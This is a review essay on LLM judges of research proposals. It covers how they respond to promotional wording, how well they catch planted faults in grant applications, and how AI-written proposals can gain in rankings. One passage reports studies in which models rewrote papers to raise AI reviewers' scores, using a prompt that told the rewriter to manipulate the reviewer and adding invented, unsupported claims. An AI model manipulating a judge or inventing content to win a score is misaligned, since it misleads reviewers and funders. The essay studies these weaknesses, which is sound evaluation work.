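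Few experiments add padding or fashionable terms to research ideas. The verbose versions by Ji and colleagues come closest, but the published results don't show whether verbosity raised or lowered scores, and none of the styles adds jargon. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes tests of an LLM scoring system on written responses instead of research ideas. Extra text without new content was unlikely to raise a score, and certain formulaic phrases had a very small positive effect (a standardised difference of 0.16). The claim that judges reward jargon in proposals has weak support, because it rests on correlations that topic could explain and the tests on written responses found little effect.

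### Does the same language sway human reviewers?

If human reviewers respond to wording as strongly as models do, replacing them with a model adds no unfairness. The best evidence for this objection comes from grant applications. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking" and "unique", appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They also studied 3,210 applications from researchers at one US university to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which are public funders.

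The median application had about one promotional word in every hundred. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, one more per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's record and for the length and readability of the text. In an application of average length there (2,859 words), that is about 29 more promotional words. An application with the median share had an estimated 14.8% chance of funding, and 46% higher odds would raise that to about 20%. For the two public funders, the published coefficient implies 34% higher odds. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* reports a similar figure of over 50% for more than 11,000 biomedical applications.

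These findings are also correlations, and some of the 139 words describe the substance of a plan. A careful applicant may have good reason to use "detailed", "reproducible" or "interdisciplinary", which are all on the list. Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, which they take as a sign that the language reflects real innovation. But this measure of novelty had no significant association with funding, so it doesn't explain why the more promotional applications were funded more often.

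They also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary". When all of these words were replaced, a language model's estimate of positive sentiment fell for about nine in ten NIH and NSF applications. No reviewer rated the altered versions. Sentiment no longer predicted funding once the analysis included the share of promotional words, so a positive tone is unlikely to explain the words' apparent benefit.

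An application's length and readability had little or no relation to whether it was funded. This agrees with the REF results, in which human scores were less closely related to reading difficulty than ChatGPT's were.

#### Non-native English

*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on how human readers judge non-native English. Scholars judged the scientific quality of abstracts that had two versions with identical content. One version met the standards of international academic English, while the other did not but remained comprehensible. The data suggest that scholars may rate the second version lower, but the effects were statistically inconclusive. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite an observational study of the medical journal *Stroke*, in which submissions from non-English-speaking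 countries had lower priority scores and acceptance rates after adjustment for other factors.

LLM reviewers hardly reacted to non-native-like English, but the human readers read text that departed more noticeably from standard English, so the two results don't show that models are fairer than people.

#### Bold abstracts at a machine learning conference

*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) measured rhetoric separately from substance in 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in voices ranging from an overly cautious statistician to well-known AI researchers. GPT-4o then compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and chose which of the two made stronger claims.

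The researchers converted these choices into a score with the Bradley–Terry model. If the original has strength s and a comparison abstract has strength t, the probability that GPT-4o chooses the original is

1 / (1 + e^−(s − t)).

One extra unit of strength therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In a separate check, GPT-4o's verdict matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88.4% of comparisons.

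Rhetorical strength had almost no correlation with the average score from ICLR's human reviewers (−0.015), and the sample is large enough to make a positive correlation above about 0.01 unlikely. Papers with bolder abstracts were later cited more often. One extra unit of rhetorical strength was associated with about 25 more citations, after adjusting for reviewer scores, subfield and year, while one extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge the whole paper, whereas many later readers look mainly at the abstract.

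LLM reviewers responded to confidence and novelty claims in ICLR papers, so they may be easier to sway than the conference's human reviewers. But the LLM experiments changed the wording of whole papers, while the human result compares different papers by their abstracts. If weaker papers tend to have bolder abstracts, human reviewers could reward boldness and the correlation could still be near zero, because the papers' lower quality would offset the reward. Giving human reviewers the same rewritten papers would allow a proper comparison.

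The other effect sizes can't be compared, because a 46% increase in the odds of funding and a change of 0.2 points in a review score have no common scale. Only the REF study measured human and model scores on the same texts with the same statistic, and there the model's scores followed reading difficulty more closely than the human scores did.

Even if models and human reviewers were equally sensitive to these features, some of the concern about models would remain. Thelwall points out that experts probably have different biases, while a single model applies the same bias to every decision, and authors who discover it can adapt. The biases of twenty reviewers may partly cancel out, but having one model read a proposal twenty times won't cancel the bias its readings share.

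### The rise in rhetorical strength after 2023

Promotional language was spreading before language models became common writing tools. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier count in which promotional words in funded NIH applications rose from about 6,000 per million in 1985 to 13,000 in 2020. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reviews similar evidence for articles, including a 25-year decline in hedges in the journal *Science*.

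In ICLR abstracts, average rhetorical strength declined slightly from 2018 to 2022, then rose sharply after 2023. To find out whether AI writing tools were responsible, Qiu and colleagues divided 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical strength and estimated statistically how much of each group's text a language model had written. The estimate rose from 9.0% in the most cautious group to 20.9% in the boldest.

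The researchers checked whether bold human prose had misled the detector. Among abstracts from 2017 to 2023, the detector's estimate stayed below 1% in every group, including the boldest. Two thirds of their 30 artificial voices produced stronger claims than the original abstracts, even though the researchers had asked for text that was "not too promotional".

They conclude that AI writing tools largely drove the increase. The tools probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't establish how much. Even in the boldest group, the method attributed only about a fifth of the text to language models. Authors who already favoured bold claims may also have adopted the tools sooner, which would explain part of the correlation. Comparing the same authors' writing before and after they began using the tools would help separate the tools' effect from differences between authors.

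## Whether the judge notices infeasible or empty proposals

A useful judge must ignore style and also lower its score when somebody damages the plan. Ji and colleagues' two success rates, SRR and AWR, count how often a judge scores the stronger of two ideas higher. Both rates combine several kinds of weakness, so they don't show which kinds a judge misses or whether it lowers the score on the right criterion.

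### Damaging the plan and keeping the tone

A researcher can test whether the judge notices an infeasible or empty proposal by changing one part of the plan, keeping the tone and length the same, and recording which scores fall. The invented passages below extend the earlier example of text messages that remind patients of appointments.

| Damage | Original passage | Damaged passage | Score that should fall |
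|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mechanism | The message should work by reminding patients who would otherwise forget. | The message should work by improving patients' attendance. | Rigour |
| Logical flaw | We will randomly assign 800 patients to receive the message or no message. | We will compare 400 patients who ask for the message with 400 who decline it. | Rigour |
| Impossible budget | Two research nurses will work on the study for a year, at a cost of £90,000. | Two research nurses will work on the study for a year, at a cost of £900. | Feasibility |

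The second flaw is serious because patients who ask for reminders may be more careful about appointments anyway. All three damaged passages are worded as confidently as the originals.

The researcher also needs a harmless edit of similar size, such as changing £90,000 to £92,000, which does the job of a paraphrase control. For each criterion k, the effect of the damage is

Dₖ = Jₖ(harmless edit) − Jₖ(damaged version),

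averaged over many proposals. If the impossible budget lowers feasibility by 2 points and novelty by 0.1, the judge has connected the fault to the right criterion. If all five criteria fall by 0.8, it has only formed a worse general opinion. Its written comments should be checked as well, since a judge can mention a fault and leave the score unchanged.

### Faults planted in six grant proposals

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* uses this approach on six applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder. All six came from one university's computer science department. Two had won funding, one had failed, and three were awaiting a decision. The researchers devised 42 ways to damage the applications, covering six aspects of quality: funding, timeline, the team's competency, alignment with the funding call,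 clarity and impact. For example, they cut budgets, allowed unrealistically little time for tasks and removed evidence of the team's skills.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reviewed the applications in three ways. It read the whole application at once, reviewed four groups of sections separately, or acted as a "council" of five reviewers with different priorities, who ranked one another's reviews before a chair combined them. Three other models then compared each review with the exact changes and voted on whether the review had identified the fault or a direct consequence of it.

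The table gives detection rates calculated from the study's published counts, with partial detections counted as half.

| Axis | Whole application | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competency | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| All faults | 16% | 29% | 16% |

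The reviewers caught misalignment most often, but for this test the researchers had altered the funding call instead of the proposal. The researchers suspect the model had learned what such calls normally contain, so an odd requirement stood out. The result may overstate how well the model would notice a proposal that doesn't fit a genuine call.

The edits on the clarity axis affect both wording and substance. Some removed explanations of acronyms or connecting phrases, which are faults of presentation, and the reviews never identified these. But others deleted the technical method from a description and left only its aim, which is close to removing the mechanism. The low detection rate therefore can't be excused as the reviewer rightly ignoring writing quality.

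The system that reviewed section by section caught the most faults, but it also scored proposals about 1.2 points lower than the other two on a six-point scale. It may have caught more partly because it criticised more. Checking how often the same complaints appeared in reviews of the undamaged proposals would give a false-alarm rate.

Its scores were also more consistent. About half of their variation reflected real differences between the versions, compared with 14% for whole-application reviews and 11% for the council. The rest was mostly disagreement between repeated reviews of the same text. The detection rates come from the written comments, so they don't show whether the relevant scores fell.

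#### What the human reviewers added

Before choosing the faults to test, the researchers asked four experienced members of EPSRC's review college, its pool of expert reviewers, to assess sections of the proposals. These reviewers objected to unexplained acronyms, dense technical passages and claims of timeliness without evidence. Their comments influenced which kinds of faults the researchers chose.

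In a later exercise, annotators rated 500 claims from human and model reviews of two proposals. They found the models' claims largely valid, but the models often raised narrow compliance points, such as data governance, that experienced reviewers consider too minor for a funding panel. The annotators agreed with the models' praise more than with their criticism. The rank correlation between how positive a claim was and how strongly annotators agreed with it was 0.43–0.73 for the three model systems and 0.26 for human reviewers.

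#### How much six proposals can support

The table rests on 7,116 reviews, but reviews of the same proposal are not independent. If m is the number of reviews per proposal and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is 1,186. Even a small correlation of 0.05, assumed for illustration, would make the 7,116 reviews equivalent to about 118 independent ones. The margin of error around the overall detection rate of 21% would then be about 7 percentage points. The contrast between alignment and clarity would remain credible, but small differences between axes would not. The results also come from six computer science proposals and one modest model, so they can't show how newer models would review applications in medicine or history.

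### Sound and unsound machine learning proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges on 1,099 proposals whose flaws arose naturally. The researchers started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a conference where reviewers rate soundness separately from novelty and presentation. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4, and unsound if it was 2 or less. They dropped papers that scored in between and papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence.

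Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, keeping the wording nearly unchanged and leaving out the results. This produced 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals. Because the ICLR reviewers had seen the results, their scores might reflect information that the proposals lacked. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

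Twelve LLM judges classified every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt described sound and unsound work, while the strict one required the judge to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear. The table uses the ICLR labels to show how often each judge approved an unsound proposal and rejected a sound one.

| Judge | Unsound approved, standard | Sound rejected, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound rejected, strict |
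|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 0.6% | 60.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 1.1% | 12.9% | 75.0% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2% | 15.4% | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 1.6% | 26.6% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 1.9% | 23.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 83.2% |
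| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 74.0% | 8.2% | 19.9% | 63.8% |

On average, the strict prompt made the judges reject more proposals, both unsound and sound, without making them better at telling the two apart. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 58.9% under the standard prompt and 58.2% under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal.

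A rule based only on the proposal's length scored 60.9%, slightly more than the average judge. The rule has a small advantage because its cut-off was set using the same proposals, but a judge should still beat a word count by a clear margin.

#### Comparing the judges with experts

The judges still performed poorly when measured against the experts' verdicts. Under the standard prompt, they approved 65% of the proposals the experts labeled unsound and rejected 9% of those labeled sound.

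The published percentages also imply that the experts agreed with the ICLR labels on about 260 of the 327 proposals, rejecting 92% of the unsound ones and 42% of the sound ones. Their balanced accuracy was 75%, compared with 69% on the same proposals for the best LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard prompt. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in judging a plan without its results. But when the experts disagreed with the labels, they usually rejected a sound proposal, whereas the judges under the standard prompt usually approved an unsound one.

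#### Obvious faults and subtle ones

Ho and colleagues also damaged 100 sound proposals by replacing their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the damaged versions. It clearly took the plans' content into account, but the fault was blatant, and the test covered only one model and one kind of damage.

Judges sometimes noted subtler faults without changing their verdicts. One unsound proposal claimed that its speech-processing method would need less computing power but listed no measure of computing use. GPT-5.4 flagged the omission as important but still approved the proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover the measurement implicitly. Ho and colleagues think such judges may give familiar datasets and comparisons more weight than a gap in testing the main claim.

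Good writing doesn't seem to explain most of the false approvals. Judges approved 71% of unsound proposals from papers with low presentation scores, 81% from those with middle scores and 77% from those with the highest scores. But extracting the proposals may have evened out the prose, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of promotional wording.

### Does excitement outweigh feasibility?

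A judge that approves weak plans may be giving an exciting goal more weight than a practical method. Human ratings from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) can help test this explanation. In 298 reviews, 79 researchers rated ideas for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. AI-generated ideas scored higher than expert ideas for novelty and slightly lower for feasibility. The gain in novelty seemed to go with higher excitement and overall scores, but the study was too small to confirm this or the lower feasibility scores.

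To estimate how much each criterion counts, a researcher can regress the overall score on the others:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × novelty + b₂ × excitement + b₃ × feasibility + b₄ × effectiveness + error.

Converting all scores to standard deviations from their averages makes the coefficients comparable. Each coefficient is then the expected change in the overall score when its criterion rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

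A simple correlation can be misleading here, because exciting ideas are often harder to carry out. Suppose that the overall score has a correlation of 0.8 with excitement and 0.1 with feasibility, and that excitement and feasibility have a correlation of −0.3 with each other. With only these two criteria, the coefficients are

excitement: (0.8 − 0.1 × (−0.3)) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.91

feasibility: (0.1 − 0.8 × (−0.3)) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.37.

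Feasibility has a clear positive weight, so these reviewers care about it. It barely shows in the correlations because the more feasible ideas also tend to be less exciting.

The choice of ideas can also hide the importance of feasibility. The 2024 study included only ideas for prompting techniques, which need little computing and were meant to be achievable within three months. When nearly every idea is feasible, feasibility can't explain much of the difference in overall scores. In an additive regression, enough excitement can also offset an impossible plan. If infeasibility should rule an idea out, the regression needs a term for ideas below a minimum feasibility score.

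Even a well-specified regression doesn't show that feasibility scores affect overall scores, since a reviewer who likes an idea may raise all its scores. Deliberately adding a flaw to a proposal and comparing its scores before and after gives better evidence. If an impossible budget lowers the feasibility score by 3 points and the overall score by 0.5, each lost point of feasibility lowers the overall score by about 0.17 points, assuming the budget affects the overall score only through feasibility.

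Other evidence doesn't support a general rule that excitement matters most to human experts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared complete proposals from different AI systems. Their overall preferences followed specificity (how concrete and detailed the methods were) especially closely. But the systems' ratings on all the criteria had correlations above 0.95, so a system that did well on one did well on nearly all, and it's hard to estimate how much each criterion mattered. Length mattered less. Between systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal in 53–59% of comparisons.

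Excitement may well count for more than feasibility when people review short ideas. A particular LLM judge's scores on each criterion, together with tests using planted faults, can show whether the same is true of that judge.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In Si and colleagues' execution study, AI-generated ideas lost points on more than effectiveness once researchers had carried them out. The table gives the human reviewers' average scores for the other criteria, on the same ten-point scale.

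| Criterion | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the expert ideas on every criterion. It is less certain that the AI-generated ideas ended up worse, because none of the differences after execution was significant when each idea was counted once.

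*IdeaScientist* (2026) objects that execution results generally mix the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever implements it. Differences in skill probably don't explain the gap here, because reviewers gave the projects based on AI and expert ideas almost the same marks for following the original plan (6.42 and 6.48) and identical marks for code quality.

The changes participants made also show how proposals can be infeasible. One AI-generated idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another named two datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed. A third included a comparison method that could not run on models with closed internals. A fourth was so vague that a participant had to invent the method, and the researchers excluded it from the study.

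Participants were allowed to replace missing datasets and unworkable comparisons, so the final scores probably understate the harm these faults would do. An automated system that followed the plan literally might have produced nothing. Such cases would make good planted faults because they are realistic and look plausible to a reader who doesn't check.

#### Did the early scores predict the later ones?

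For the 24 AI-generated ideas, overall scores before and after execution had a correlation of −0.09. For excitement the correlation was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to score lower afterward. But with only 24 ideas, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.09. For the 19 expert ideas, the correlations were 0.16 for overall scores and 0.21 for excitement, which are also compatible with no relationship. The study can't test whether feasibility scores would have predicted success better, because it compared only novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.

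*HindSight* (2026) compares LLM judges' scores for generated ideas with the impact of matching research published later. Ideas that the judges rated as more novel tended to do worse on this measure. The study's explanation is that the judges rewarded ambitious, novel framing and saw technically grounded ideas as incremental, even though those ideas turned out to anticipate real work.

That explanation is plausible, but part of the negative correlation may come from the measure itself. An unusual idea is less likely to match anything published soon afterwards, even if it is good. *HindSight* acknowledges this bias towards conformity. It also did not vary the wording of a fixed idea, so it cannot separate the effect of novel framing from that of speculative content.

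Another approach is to train models on measured outcomes instead of opinions about how promising an idea sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does this, and cites earlier work that trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas would perform better in experiments. Models trained this way could still learn to favour a style of writing if successful papers tend to share it.

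The data from the 43 executed projects are public, so researchers could have LLM judges score the original proposals and compare those scores with the results. But 43 ideas are too few to detect a modest correlation reliably. A study needs about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

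## Why AI-written proposals can gain from these biases

A language model can supply a proposal's idea, its wording, or both. If LLM judges reward features that are common in AI writing, a proposal worded by a model gains an advantage unrelated to its substance, even when the judge doesn't know who wrote it.

The argument that AI-written proposals can gain from these biases depends on three claims: models write in a recognisable style, judges give higher scores to text with some features of that style, and a contest that keeps only the top few proposals turns a small advantage in score into a large share of the places. The third claim follows from arithmetic, but the first two need evidence, and most of that evidence comes from complete papers rather than proposals.

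### What distinguishes AI writing

*LLM-REVal* compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with 100 that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The AI-written papers were 17% shorter and had shorter sentences, but their vocabulary was more varied, with distinct words making up 43% of the text, compared with 26% for the human papers. Their Flesch–Kincaid grade was also higher, at 13.3 against 11.5. Shorter sentences lower that grade, so the AI papers must have used longer words, with about 0.23 more syllables per word on average.

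The rhetorical strength of ICLR abstracts rose after 2023, but AI prose can be more hedged as well as bolder. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 papers. The new versions contained more emphasis words, such as "robust", and more hedges, such as "may". Hedges lowered scores in the controlled tests, so any gain from such rewriting must come from something other than the added hedges.

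Across all 200 papers in *LLM-REVal*, scores rose with vocabulary variety (a correlation of 0.28) and grade level (0.19), and fell with length (−0.19). These correlations are weak evidence that judges reward the features themselves, because they pool the human and AI papers. If the AI papers scored higher for any reason, every feature more common in them than in the human papers would correlate with the score, even if it were unrelated to the score within each group.

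These AI papers were shorter, so a preference for longer text, one common explanation, can't have helped them.

### What happens when a model rewrites human papers

Rewriting existing papers gives a more direct test, because the research stays the same. In *LLM-REVal*, a model polished human-written papers one paragraph at a time to change the phrasing but not the content. The average score rose as the model polished more of the text, from 5.69 before polishing to 5.94 with 40% polished. Most of the papers' measured features also moved towards those of AI-written papers.

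The size of that gain is uncertain. The full set of 100 human papers averaged 5.94, so the polished ones started below average. If the researchers chose them for their low scores, regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the gain, but it doesn't explain why more polishing brought higher scores.

Another result from the same study shows how much regression to the mean can matter. A DeepSeek reviewer rejected 22 of the AI-written papers, and a DeepSeek model revised them in response to the reviews. The DeepSeek reviewer's average score then rose by 0.30. Among three other reviewers that scored both versions, GPT-4o's average rose by 0.10, Qwen3's by 0.19 and Gemini 2.5's not at all. Regression to the mean inflates only the DeepSeek figure, because only DeepSeek's scores determined which papers were selected. A preference for revisions by a related model could also have raised that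 figure.

Baumann and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their 60 ICLR submissions at random. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote each paper for about $0.25, using one of four prompts, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the rewritten papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across all 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer.

But this figure reflects more than style. The rewriter received the paper's first AI review, with instructions to address its criticisms and raise the score. One of the four prompts included an instruction to manipulate the reviewer. Most edits were stylistic, but the more substantive ones were mostly inventions, such as interpretations the experiments didn't support.

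In the study of six rhetorical features, rewriters made all six supposedly helpful changes without seeing a review. Scores rose by less than 0.45 points, and hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting. A good part of the other study's 0.45-point gain may therefore come from answering the reviewer's complaints or from invented content, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and reviewers. Invented content would be even harder for a judge to catch in a proposal.

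*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows, for complete papers, that authors can gain considerably more by optimising their presentation against a particular AI reviewer. But in the study of rhetorical features, Claude Sonnet 5 gave nearly every rewrite a lower score. Having a model reword a proposal can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the judge.

### How a small bonus becomes a large share of the places

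Suppose that half of the proposals in a competition come from human authors and half from AI, and that quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores quality perfectly, except that it adds a style bonus b to every AI proposal. If a fraction f of all proposals advances, the cut-off score c satisfies

½[1 − Φ(c)] + ½[1 − Φ(c − b)] = f,

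where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With b = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the cut-off is 1.45. Then 12.6% of the AI proposals and 7.4% of the human ones advance, so AI takes 12.6/(12.6 + 7.4) = 63% of the places. If only the top hundredth advances, the cut-off is 2.50, the success rates are 1.38% and 0.62%, and AI takes 69%.

| Style bonus (standard deviations) | AI share of the top half | AI share of the top tenth | AI share of the top hundredth |
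|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 63% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% | 80% |

The share grows because a normal distribution thins out quickly at the top. If AI proposals get a bonus of b, there are e^(bs − b²/2) of them for every human proposal with the same score s. With a bonus of 0.3, this ratio is 1.5 at the cut-off for the top tenth and 2.0 at the cut-off for the top hundredth.

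In a competition with 1,000 proposals and 100 places, each group would win 50 places without the bonus. With it, AI proposals win 63 and human proposals win 37, so 13 human proposals lose their places to slightly weaker AI proposals. The average quality of the winners falls only from 1.76 to 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the harm in this example is almost entirely unfairness to the 13 displaced authors. But if the AI proposals were really 0.3 standard deviations weaker, the bonus would cancel out the difference, and each group would win half the places even though human authors deserved 63%.

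The bonus also puts pressure on authors to use AI wording. An author of average ability who adopts it when nobody else does raises their chance of reaching the top tenth from 10% to 16%. If everybody else uses it, an author who refuses has a chance of only about 6%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that both groups' scores are equally spread out. If the AI proposals had the same bonus of 0.3 but their scores varied 20% less, they would take 52% of the top tenth and only 38% of the top hundredth. Their smaller spread would give them fewer very high scores, which matters more when fewer proposals advance.

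A bonus of 0.3 is modest compared with the advantage that AI papers had in *LLM-REVal*. In pairs with the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human paper in 26%, with ties in the rest. Counting each tie as half a win gives the AI papers 70%. For two normal distributions with equal spread, that corresponds to a gap of

√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.74 standard deviations.

The AI papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94, so the gap looks small in points. But the scores clustered near the acceptance line of 6, so 78% of the AI papers passed and only 49% of the human ones did. The gap of 0.74 reflects every difference between the papers, so style may account for only part of it.

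### AI-written work compared with human work

In *LLM-REVal*, the system that wrote the AI papers saved time by predicting its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Invented results can be cleaner and more favourable than real ones, so the AI papers may have scored higher because of these results. The human papers may also have contained some AI-written text, which would narrow the score gap caused by style.

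To find out whether people shared the model reviewer's preference, the researchers chose the 15 pairs in which the AI paper's lead was widest and asked 13 annotators to pick the better paper. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written what. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (57%) and the AI paper in 10 (33%), with three ties. The annotators didn't share the model's strong preference in these pairs, but the split could easily be chance (p = 0.25), so it doesn't show that people prefer human papers. Some disagreement was likely anyway, because choosing the widest gaps also selects the pairs in which the model's random errors most favoured AI.

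#### Research questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared shorter texts. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions of about 25 words each, which a language model reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five new ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored originality, non-obviousness and how well each question addressed a gap in earlier work.

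For 50 of the authors' questions, two human experts also compared the question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions. The table shows which question each evaluator found less obvious.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

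The design exaggerates the judges' preference for AI. If all six questions were equally good and the judge scored them independently, one of the five AI questions would still come first 83% of the time. On the full benchmark, with all six questions side by side, Gemini scored a GPT-5.5 question highest for non-obviousness in 79% of cases and declared a tie in 12%, which is about what equal quality would produce.

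The best-of-five advantage doesn't fully explain Gemini's scores for addressing a gap. If the questions were equal in quality, the authors' question would come first or tie for first at least 17% of the time, but it did so in only 11% of cases. Gemini therefore favoured AI questions on this criterion. The experts thought that many of these questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the papers the model had read. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly about narrowness, Gemini also rated GPT-5.5's questions as more tied to their sources than the authors' questions. Gemini could detect this weakness, but its novelty scores didn't reflect it.

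This study can't show a preference for AI wording over human wording, because a model worded the authors' questions too. It also gives a reason to doubt the assumption of equal spread. Gemini's non-obviousness scores for GPT-5.5's best questions had a standard deviation of 0.25, versus 0.87 for the authors' questions. Taking the best of five reduces the spread, but probably not by that much.

#### The authors' next idea against an instant rewrite

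In one comparison, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* pairs two later versions of each of 26 early research ideas, both worded by the same language model. One is the version that the idea's authors later carried out, which the model wrote up from the abstract of their next paper, leaving out the results. The other is the model's own rewrite of the early idea, produced in one step without searching the literature or testing anything. A newer model judged every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

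| Criterion | Authors' version preferred | Instant rewrite preferred | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |

With the wording held roughly constant, the judge strongly preferred the human ideas on novelty and excitement, which counts against a general preference for AI ideas. But its overall preferences were almost evenly split, and it preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs. The differences in feasibility and effectiveness could be due to chance. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504, which may have made their plans look more complete.

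When the judge could search the literature, the authors' lead over the rewrites on novelty fell from 19–3 to 13–9. The researchers attribute this to the authors making specific claims in a crowded field, so the search found similar work, while some of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything. A vague proposal can therefore look more original than a precise one. This would help AI proposals whenever they are vaguer than human ones, but it would also help any human author who wrote vaguely.

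### Does each judge favour its own relatives?

Self-preference is a rival explanation for these results. If a judge favours text from its own model family, an author gains only by using a model related to the judge. One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so familiar text has low perplexity. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, cites earlier work in which judges preferred text with low perplexity. It also cites evidence that clinical LLM judges may favour AI answers over human ones, partly because of the AI answers' length and style.

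*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own output and also favour models that behave like them. The same AI prose may be familiar to judges from different model families, so this preference could help AI-written text with many judges at once.

Simple self-preference can't explain the main result of *LLM-REVal*. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers and the original reviews, but the researchers also tested other reviewers on three of the ten topics. GPT-4o scored the AI papers 0.18 points higher than the human ones, and Gemini 2.5 scored them 0.35 higher, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek.

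Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for rewritten papers more than Claude did, and they consider this consistent with self-preference. But GPT models had written every new version, so Claude may simply be less impressed by rewriting. To separate the explanations, researchers need text from both families. If J_A(b) is judge A's average score for text from family B, self-preference is

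[J_A(a) − J_A(b)] − [J_B(a) − J_B(b)].

If family A's proposals are better, both brackets rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Calculating either bracket requires proposals from both families.

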